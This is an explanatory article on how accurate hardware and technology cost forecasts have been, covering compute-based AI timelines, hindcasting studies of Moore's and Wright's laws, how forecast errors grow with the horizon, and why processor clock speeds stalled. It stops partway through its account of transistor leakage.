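# How often hardware forecasts fail, and what that means for AI timelines based on compute

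## What is a hardware forecast, and why do AI timelines rest on one?

A hardware forecast is a prediction of how fast, how cheap or how plentiful computing machinery will be at some future date. Most are extrapolations, made by fitting a trend to past data and assuming that it will continue. The best-known example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular interval. Since 1975, the usual figure has been a doubling about every two years.

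For decades, some researchers have used the same kind of extrapolation to estimate when AI will reach human ability. These estimates are called AI timelines. AI systems have generally improved when developers trained them with more computation, or "compute", so a forecast of compute is indirectly a forecast of AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, a prominent example of this approach, treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

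### What people mean by "Moore's law"

In loose use the phrase covers at least five quantities, which have grown at very different rates.

A transistor is a microscopic switch, and Moore's law in the strict sense concerns only how many of them fit on a chip. Clock speed is the number of cycles a chip runs through per second. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, explains in a primer on AI chips that transistor counts and clock speeds rose together for decades because smaller transistors run faster and use less energy. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors can run faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. When it broke down in the mid-2000s, clock speeds stalled, but transistor counts kept rising.

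Chips have since become faster mostly by doing more operations at once. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* gives a doubling time of roughly two years for the speed of GPUs, the graphics chips that do much of the world's AI work. The main causes are smaller transistors and more cores, the units on a chip that calculate side by side. Less precise arithmetic has also helped. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. "Operations per second" is therefore not a perfectly fixed unit, since it depends on how many bits each number has.

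Energy per operation matters because a data center can run only as many chips as its power supply allows. The same overview gives the efficiency gain as roughly 40% a year. But its example, a 2024 Nvidia chip that does three times as much computation per watt as one from 2020, works out to closer to 30% a year.

Most timeline models use price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. It can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. To measure the market-wide trend, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid for them. The result has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The measure adjusts for the number of bits used in the arithmetic, so lower precision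 does not inflate it, but it does include profit margins. Google's TPU v6e appears about two and a half times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets its own chips at close to cost while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. A price war could therefore raise price-performance without any engineering advance.

Total installed compute counts all the chips in the world, each weighted by its speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Not all of those chips were running yet, and OpenAI had access to only about 10% to 15% of the compute that was running. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. That is faster than any property of a single chip has grown, because buyers kept adding chips as well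 as getting better ones.

### Exponential growth on a logarithmic scale

All these forecasts assume exponential growth, which means multiplication by the same factor every year. Suppose price-performance starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. It reaches 1.4 after one year, 1.96 after two, 2.74 after three and about 29 after ten. On an ordinary graph, this growth is a curve that keeps getting steeper. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, it is a straight line, because each year adds the same amount, log₁₀ 1.4, or about 0.146. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, so price-performance rises by 0.146 orders of magnitude a year and takes almost seven years to rise by one.

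Small differences in slope matter a good deal over time. At 1.3× a year the ten-year figure is about 14 instead of 29.

### From chips to a date

Let $S$ be what a developer spends on compute in a year, $P$ the number of operations a dollar buys, and $F$ the fraction of those operations that goes into one training run. The run's training compute is then

$$C = S \times P \times F.$$

$F$ rises when the developer gives the run more of its chips or lets it go on for longer. In practice, it is well below one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for serving users, and that in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some authors define spending, $S$, as the cost of the training run itself. A longer run then already raises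 $S$, so multiplying by $F$ would count the extra time twice.

Effective compute also takes account of better algorithms:

$$E = C \times A.$$

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the multiplier exactly. If a new training method needs only $C/f$ operations to match what an old method achieves with $C$, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of $f$. A gain of 3 means that one operation now achieves what three did before. The same paper notes that $f$ can depend on $C$, so an improvement may be worth more in a large run than in a small one. A model with a single number for $A$ assumes there is no such dependence. Estimates of $A$'s growth still cluster near 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites about that rate for the fall in the price of reaching a fixed test score, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, and finds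 it close to the rate for training.

The last step is a comparison with an assumed requirement $R$, the effective compute that would suffice for the level of AI in question. If effective compute today is $E_0$ and grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\log (R/E_0)}{\log g}.$$

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Tom Davidson's best guess, for example, is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to perform 20% of them. Training compute for the largest language models is now growing about 5× a year, and better algorithms contribute another 3×, so effective compute grows about 15× a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. At that pace, crossing the gap takes 3.4 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses slightly older estimates, 3.6× for compute and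 3.0× for algorithms, and multiplies them to get 10.7×, which would make it 3.9 years. (Davidson's own model is more complex because it lets AI speed up its own development.) The four orders of magnitude are by far the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has built the system they describe and compute is only a rough guide to ability even among existing systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute.

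### How much of the growth comes from better chips

A hardware forecast covers less than its name suggests, because growth in training compute also comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.43× a year for growth in computation per dollar. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) does the calculation in reverse, starting from 1.4× for hardware and deriving 3.57× for investment.

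Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the total growth is its share of the total logarithm.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth in training compute | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the run | 3.5× | 78% | 46% |
| Price-performance of chips | 1.43× | 22% | 13% |
| Better algorithms | 3× | none | 41% |
| All together | 5× (15× with algorithms) | 100% | 100% |

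Epoch AI's breakdown by physical cause gives a similar picture. It splits the growth since 2018 into the speed of each chip (1.41× a year), the number of chips (1.69×) and the length of the run (1.53×). In logarithmic terms, chip speed accounts for about 27% of the growth, slightly more than price-performance does in the table, and buyers paid for some of that speed through higher chip prices. OpenAI's disclosures also fit this picture. The power capacity of its data centers rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold. Additional power accounts for about four-fifths of that increase, and more computation per watt accounts for the rest. This is more a consistency check than a separate measurement, because Epoch calculated the computing power from the electrical power and assumptions about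 which chips OpenAI had.

For the past few years, extrapolating AI compute has mostly meant extrapolating investment. Unlike a chip trend, an investment trend depends on revenue and on what investors believe. It also cannot continue at its present rate of 3.5× a year for long, because that would multiply spending more than 500-fold in five years, and Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, improvements in chip price-performance have to supply most of the remaining growth in training compute, so chips matter more the further out a forecast goes. A timeline that ends around 2050, as Cotra's did, therefore depends heavily on chip progress, while one that ends in 2028 depends mainly on spending.

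### Four ways for a forecast to fail

A simple hardware forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and either its level or its slope can be wrong. If only the level is wrong, the forecast is off by the same factor at every date. This error is easy to make because even current compute is uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

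An error in a forecast's assumed rate of improvement compounds, so it matters little at first and a great deal later. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to a wrong rate. The forecast assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the later estimate was 200%.

A forecast can get the date of an event wrong by misjudging the level of compute or its growth rate. It can also misjudge how much compute the event requires, which makes the date wrong even if it predicts the growth of compute perfectly. Two errors can cancel and leave the date right by luck. How far a given mistake shifts the date depends on how fast the trend grows. Underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten makes the date ten months too early if effective compute grows 15× a year. If only price-performance were growing, at 1.4× a year, the same mistake would make the date nearly seven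 years too early.

The remaining kind of failure is a regime change, or break, which is a lasting change in the growth rate after the forecaster has fitted a trend line. The line may have matched past data very well. Growth can either speed up or slow down. The compute used in training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, and anyone who had extrapolated the earlier trend would have forecast far too little.

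Breaks in a trend are hard to tell from noise while they are happening. On Epoch AI's measure, price-performance rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, and a forecaster could reasonably have concluded from those eighteen months that progress had stalled. Then Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, and price-performance began to roughly double each year. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI finds some sign of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. The choice of data can even create a break. When Epoch AI fitted the history of training compute, it left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them makes growth in the largest models' training compute appear faster before their release and slower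 afterwards.

### Why there is no single failure rate

If a forecaster in 2023 predicts that price-performance will grow 1.4× a year and the true rate turns out to be 1.5×, the outcome will be 15% above the forecast after two years and about twice the forecast after ten. A judge who allows an error of 25% would pass the forecast at three years and fail it at four, while one who allows a factor of two would pass it for the whole decade. For someone who cares only about when a tenfold improvement arrives, the predicted date would be 14 months too late. Statisticians have formulas for how quickly such errors should grow with the forecast horizon, but these don't determine how much error is too much.

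The metric makes as much difference as the horizon or the tolerance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while its raw compute grew 2.6×. A forecast of 2.6× would have been exactly right for raw compute but far too low for running agents, which is what many buyers wanted the chips to do. The starting year also matters. In Epoch AI's breakdown of training runs, chip speed grows 1.4× a year if the data begin in 2018 and 1.6× if they begin in 2017. Over ten years, forecasts based on those two rates would differ by a factor of almost four.

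## How accurate are trend forecasts when tested on the past?

Researchers can test a forecasting method on old data. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compare it with what happened later. Such a forecast is called a hindcast. It is a harder test than fitting a line to the whole record, because that line is fitted to the later data too.

Computing alone has too few long price records to support statistics, so researchers have pooled data on many technologies, from transistors to beer. They mostly use inflation-adjusted unit costs. In computing, unit cost is the inverse of price-performance, so when the cost of an operation halves, a dollar buys twice as many operations.

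### Moore's law and Wright's law

In this literature, "Moore's law" is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and it is applied to technologies of all kinds. The main alternative is Wright's law, or the experience curve, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. A forecaster using Wright's law, unlike one using Moore's law, therefore also has to predict how much the industry will produce.

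Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four variants on 62 technologies, which included chemicals, energy, computer hardware and a few other goods. The records covered 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data, extended the curve forward and measured the gap between forecast and actual cost on a logarithmic scale.

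Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap between them appeared at long horizons and was borderline statistically significant. One variant that combined the two laws fit past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. A good fit with poor forecasts is a standard symptom of fitting too many parameters to too little data. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

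The headline figure for error growth, 2.5% a year, is easy to misread because it refers to the square root of the logarithmic error. The team's forecast for home solar power, made with data up to 2009, shows the size of the expected errors more clearly. It put the cost at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and at 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

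Why do two such different laws perform so similarly? Sahal gave the answer in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production $X$ grows exponentially at rate $r$ while cost $p$ changes exponentially at rate $\mu$, which is negative when cost falls:

$$X = X_0 e^{rt}, \qquad p = p_0 e^{\mu t}.$$

Solving the first equation for time gives $t = \frac{1}{r}\log(X/X_0)$. Putting that into the second gives

$$p = p_0 \left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{\mu/r},$$

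which is Wright's law with the exponent $\mu/r$. As long as production grows exponentially, anything that follows one law also follows the other.

Real data come close to this. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated all three numbers separately for 51 products. For transistors, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.582 and cost changed at −0.498, which implies an exponent of −0.856. The direct estimate was −0.849, or a 44% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production. For solar modules, the implied exponent was −0.381 and the direct estimate was −0.380. The match was much worse for wind turbines (−0.106 against −0.071), whose production grew unevenly.

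Lafond and colleagues also repeated the comparison between the laws, this time basing each forecast on five yearly changes. They gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, yet it did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too. Part of the reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps, so it adds little information beyond the date. Yearly growth in magnesium production, for instance, had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 0.21 for cumulative production.

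So Wright's law and Moore's law were almost equally accurate in industries whose output grew steadily, but that would probably change if growth sped up or slowed down sharply. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such a change to test this. AI chips may supply one, because spending on them cannot keep growing at its present rate. If the growth rate of cumulative transistor production had halved, the Moore's law forecast would have stayed the same, but Wright's law would have implied a cost decline of 22% a year instead of 39%, which over a decade is a 12-fold fall instead of a 146-fold one.

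Lafond and colleagues stress that the link between production and cost in Wright's law is well established as a correlation but not as a cause, and lower prices can themselves raise demand and therefore production. The forecaster also has to decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* shows that for electrolyzers, machines that make hydrogen from water, different but defensible choices lead to materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. Someone forecasting AI chip costs would have to choose between counting only AI chips and counting all advanced chips, whose output has grown more slowly.

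### How errors should grow with the horizon

Knowing that one law beats another does not tell a forecaster how far off to expect to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived an answer from a simple model, the random walk with drift. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change in log cost. The shock $n_t$ is the departure from that average in year $t$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $K$, the volatility.

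Forecasting with a random walk differs from the usual practice of fitting a straight line. Suppose a shortage pushes a price 20% above its trend. Someone who has fitted a line expects the price to fall back to it. In a random walk, the next year's change starts from the higher price, so the effect of the shortage is permanent. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

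Applying the equation $\tau$ times gives the cost $\tau$ years ahead:

$$y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \mu\tau + (n_{t+1} + n_{t+2} + \dots + n_{t+\tau}).$$

The forecaster does not know the true drift and has to estimate it as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. Call the estimate $\hat\mu$. The forecast is then $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$, and the error is the difference between the outcome and the forecast:

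$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + n_{t+2} + \dots + n_{t+\tau}).$$

The sum contains $\tau$ independent shocks, each with variance $K^2$, so its variance is $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift is an average of $m$ changes and has variance $K^2/m$. Multiplying it by $\tau$ multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. Since past shocks determine one part of the error and future shocks the other, the two variances add:

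$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2 A, \qquad A = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The $\tau$ term in $A$ comes from accumulated shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. On its own, it makes the typical error grow with the square root of the horizon. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from uncertainty about the drift. It makes the typical error grow in proportion to the horizon, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. With five years of data and a 20-year horizon, the first term is 20 and the second is 80.

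Measuring quarterly instead of yearly improves the estimate of volatility but hardly helps with the drift. The estimated drift is the difference between the last and first values divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel when the changes are added up. Epoch AI's series for the price-performance of AI chips starts in 2023. With three years of data and a ten-year horizon, $A$ is 10 + 33, so more than three-quarters of the variance comes from not knowing the drift.

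(There is one more complication. The forecaster has to estimate the volatility too, and with a short record the estimate may be far too low. Measured against the estimated volatility, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for a five-year window.)

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They based each forecast on five yearly changes in cost and made every forecast the data allowed. This gave 8,212 forecasts, including 6,391 that looked no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors. To see how large the errors should be, they simulated cost histories with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones and repeated the procedure on them.

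The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that one year's shock partly carries over into the next:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

Here $v_t$ is a fresh shock and $\theta$ is the share of last year's shock that returns. When $\theta$ is positive, good years tend to follow good years, and these runs carry the cost further from the forecast than independent shocks would. The variance of the error becomes

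$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\,\frac{\left[(1+\theta)^2 - 2\theta/m\right]A - 2\theta}{1+\theta^2}.$$

For long records and horizons, this is close to the old variance multiplied by $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$. Setting $\theta = 0.63$ makes the multiplier 1.9, about the size of the excess, and the simulated errors then match the real ones at almost every horizon.

However, Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the observed ones, rather than measuring autocorrelation directly. When they averaged the estimates from individual technologies, they got about 0.25, which they rejected as too low after running simulations. Short records make such estimates unreliable, so the discrepancy may mean little. But it may also mean that something besides carry-over is enlarging the errors, and occasional changes in the drift are an obvious candidate. When Lafond and colleagues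 adapted the model to Wright's law, the best-matching value changed with the length of the window and the maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the model is not quite right. The error bars can still be about the right width, since they are based on real forecast errors, but the explanation for that width is much less certain.

### Ten years of transistor costs

The transistor record has 38 yearly costs, which give 37 yearly changes. The drift in log cost is −0.50 a year, equivalent to a 39% annual fall in cost, and the volatility is 0.24. The median forecast is that log cost will fall by 5 over ten years, making transistors 148 times cheaper.

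The error depends on $A = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7$. Without autocorrelation, one standard deviation would be $0.24 \times \sqrt{12.7} = 0.86$, or a factor of 2.4 in cost. With $\theta = 0.63$, the 12.7 becomes 22.9, and one standard deviation is 1.15, or a factor of 3.2. That gives roughly a two-in-three chance that cost will fall by a factor of 47 to 470, and a 95% chance that it will fall by a factor of 15 to about 1,500.

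An error of a factor of 3.2 is not very impressive for a cost forecast, but it is quite good for predicting a date. Transistor costs fell so quickly that this factor corresponds to only 2.3 years of progress (1.15 divided by 0.50). A forecaster who said that a 148-fold fall would take ten years should have expected to be wrong by two or three years.

The same calculation for other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates and the full length of each record, shows how little the two kinds of error have to do with each other:

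| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Median fall in cost over ten years | One standard deviation, as a factor | One standard deviation, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 2.1 | 7.3 |
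| Primary aluminum | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | 1.5 | 19 |

Aluminum has the smallest error in cost and by far the largest error in time, because the error in time depends on the ratio of volatility to drift, the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. Their fitted line puts volatility at 0.02 plus 0.76 times drift, so the ratio is around 0.8 for fast technologies and much higher for slow ones. Transistors were unusually steady, so it would be unwise to treat them as typical even of hardware. For a technology improving as fast as transistors did, the line implies a volatility of 0.40, which would raise the error in the date from 2.3 years to 3.8.

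AI timelines forecast dates, and when compute is growing quickly, a large error in its level becomes a fairly small error in the date. If effective compute grows 15× a year, an error of a factor of 3.2 amounts to about five months. This conversion works only while the trend continues. If growth slows, compute falls further below the forecast, and each factor of two takes longer to make up.

### Are breaks too rare to matter?

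Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in trend in their data. They did not model these breaks, but their totals include the resulting errors. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

The best evidence that drifts rarely change comes from varying the length of the window of past data. Errors fell steadily as the window grew from 4 years to 16, about as much as they should if the drift were constant. If drifts changed often, adding older data would eventually have made forecasts worse. The pattern continued up to 35 years, although only five technologies had records long enough to test windows of that length. Squared errors also grew no faster with the forecast horizon than the formula allows, which is reassuring because a drift that wandered over time could make them grow faster.

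Farmer and Lafond also found little sign of heavy tails, meaning extreme errors that occur more often than their model implies. This is limited evidence against breaks in the trend, because a break need not produce an extreme error in any one year. If costs had been falling by 39% a year and started falling by 20%, each year would look unremarkable.

The most serious of several reasons to be more cautious than Farmer and Lafond is their choice of technologies. They left out 13 that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, gasoline, refined sugar and nuclear power, whose cost rose about 14% a year. That makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement on the full record, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten could be excluded, along with the bad forecasts made at its turning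 point. Such a reversal happened with coal plants, whose construction cost fell for decades and began to rise around 1980.

The data were already selective before anyone tested a forecast. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data were available, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have a "strong sample bias" because they come from published studies of experience curves. Researchers are more likely to publish data on products that follow such a curve.

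The 53 technologies are also an odd sample for drawing conclusions about computing. Thirty-nine are chemicals and metals, and only four are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. The chemical data come largely from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the 1973 oil shock, which would have been an excellent test. Because the number of possible forecasts rises with the square of a record's length, a single 79-year series on American milk supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, about a third. Farmer and Lafond found much the same results when they gave every technology equal weight and when they removed half of the technologies at random, so the conclusion does not depend on milk. But there is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because they all come from about a thousand yearly cost figures and neighboring forecasts share most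 of their data. The simulations used to test statistical significance account for this overlap, but they cannot add independent examples of a break.

Evidence is thinnest at long horizons, where a break in the trend would matter most. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one 20-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond could detect no bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast. With so few technologies, this could be chance, but it is also consistent with trends tending to slow as they age. However, Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which would have made a simple extrapolation too pessimistic.

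Wide error bars also make breaks in a trend hard to detect. Suppose the drift of transistor costs had halved at the start of the ten-year forecast. Log cost would have fallen by 2.5 instead of 5, a miss of just over two standard deviations, which a forecaster would probably notice. If the drift had halved after five years, the miss would have been about one standard deviation and would have looked like chance. The data could contain many breaks like this without making the overall statistics look wrong.

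The claim therefore seems right for an average over many improving technologies and about a decade ahead. It is much less reassuring for anyone relying on a single trend for longer than that, and several hardware trends have slowed markedly. The three hindcasting studies are also not independent confirmations, because Farmer co-wrote all of them and they use the same database. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) synthesizes a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford, but it is not an outside check because Lafond is one of the main contributors.

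### Experts and S-curves

An alternative to extrapolating is to ask experts in the technology. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert surveys with statistical forecasts based on either Moore's law or Wright's law. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various past years, against actual costs in 2019.

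The statistical methods were more accurate than the experts, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the work by the climate research center CMCC. The methods' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the actual cost, and their median forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. Overconfidence was part of the experts' problem, since their ranges tended to be too narrow.

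But both approaches were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were above the actual cost, even though no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, probably caused this by changing the structure of the whole energy sector. If so, the trend broke in a favorable direction, toward lower costs. The change would also have affected all six technologies at once, so the result is closer to one observation than to six. Meng and colleagues warn against assuming that models will beat experts in most cases.

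Together with Farmer and Lafond's long-horizon results, where progress was slower than forecast, this leaves no good case for a standard correction in either direction. Experts also err in both directions. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for forecasting its costs. This matters most for new technologies, which have no long record to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. The forecaster then looks up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies of that type. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges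 overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

A forecaster who thinks exponential growth must end can fit an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. S-curves usually describe how much of a technology people use, so they could supply the production forecast that Wright's law needs. But Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when the data already cover 30% of the curve. Anyone who fits a ceiling to the growth of AI compute therefore risks forecasting the slowdown too early.

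Wagenvoort corrects the bias by simulating growth records, with the growth rate and noise estimated from the real one, and measuring how far the fitted ceilings fall short. Elsewhere in the thesis, Wagenvoort compiled 120 historical growth records and used their common shape to guide new forecasts. In hindcasts, the resulting ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should, but they are extremely wide. For world solar power in 2050, the 90% range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this forecast with a narrower range of 18 to 290, which is still a factor of 16.

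## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising?

Processor clock speeds rose by about 30% a year for 25 years, then almost stopped rising. Intel's 8088 chip ran at 5 megahertz (million cycles a second) in 1979. By late 2004, Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, or billion cycles a second). Gruener put the increase at more than 750-fold in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. Another 22 years at the same rate would have taken clock speeds to about 1,300 GHz. Instead, Intel's next desktop chips will reach 5.5 GHz, according to leaked specifications reported in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* (Haslam, 2026).

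Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. Engineers could keep making transistors smaller, but they could no longer lower the voltage at the same pace, and at a fixed voltage, faster chips soon became too hot to cool cheaply.

### How smaller transistors made chips faster

A transistor has a terminal called the gate, which turns it on when it holds enough charge. Switching a transistor on and off means putting charge on the gate and then draining it away. The gate and its wiring store charge as a capacitor does. If their capacitance is $C$ and the supply voltage is $V$, each on-off cycle turns an amount of energy $CV^2$ into heat. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, multiplies this by the clock frequency $f$ and by the fraction $\alpha$ of clock cycles in which the transistor switches. The result is the switching power:

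$$P = \alpha C V^2 f.$$

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by a factor $k$, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate. The engineers also divide the supply voltage and the threshold voltage by $k$. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on.

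1. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by $k^2$ and the thickness by $k$, so capacitance falls by $k$.
2. The current through a switched-on transistor depends on the square of the gap between supply voltage and threshold voltage. That square falls by $k^2$, but the thinner insulator strengthens the gate's effect by $k$, so the current falls by only $k$.
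3. The time to switch is the charge, $CV$, divided by the current. The charge falls by $k^2$ and the current by $k$, so switching takes $1/k$ as long and the clock can run $k$ times as fast.
4. Power per transistor changes by $\frac{1}{k} \times \frac{1}{k^2} \times k = \frac{1}{k^2}$.
5. Each transistor also takes up $1/k^2$ of its former area, so power per unit of area stays the same.

The smaller chip therefore holds more transistors, runs faster and is no harder to cool. Dennard and colleagues checked the rule by building transistors at two sizes that differed by a factor of $k = 5$. When they rescaled voltage and current by five, the small transistor behaved almost exactly like the large one, though they thought such a close match was partly luck.

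They also reported two things that did not scale. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals cross a shrunken wire no faster than before, even though the transistors at each end are faster. The small current that leaks through a transistor when it is switched off "does not scale as desired". Thirty years later, this leakage was the main reason voltages stopped falling.

### One generation, with and without a lower voltage

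Manufacturers typically shrank the length and width of transistors by a factor of about 1.4 every two or three years, so twice as many fit into the same area. The table applies one such step to a hypothetical chip with 100 million transistors, ignoring leakage.

| | Old chip | New chip, voltage lowered | New chip, voltage unchanged | New chip, voltage unchanged, power held at 60 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
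| Transistors | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Supply voltage | 1.4 V | 1.0 V | 1.4 V | 1.4 V |
| Energy per switch (old chip = 1) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | 2.0 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 1.4 GHz |
| Chip power | 60 W | 60 W | 120 W | 60 W |
| Transistors × clock speed (old chip = 1) | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

With a lower voltage, the chip gets 2.8 times the switching capacity for the same power. At the old voltage, the same improvement doubles the power from 60 W to 120 W, and a second generation would double it again to 240 W. Air cooling can handle only about 130 W, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). A designer limited to 60 W gets only 1.4 times the capacity, by slowing the clock or leaving half of the new transistors idle.

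Real chips fell between these cases, because engineers still managed to lower the voltage a little. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* puts the growth in switches per unit of energy at 2.8× per generation in the good years and 2× later. A 2× gain is just enough to run twice as many transistors at the old clock speed, so clock speeds leveled off instead of falling.

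### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is never completely off. The threshold voltage sets the height of an energy barrier, and heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to get over it. The leakage current is

$$I_{\text{leak}} = I_0\, e^{-V_{\text{th}}/(nU)}.$$

Here $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold voltage, $I_0$ is a constant, and $n$, usually around 1.3, reflects how well the gate controls the barrier. The thermal voltage $U$ measures how much energy heat gives an electron. It is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and depends only on temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it.

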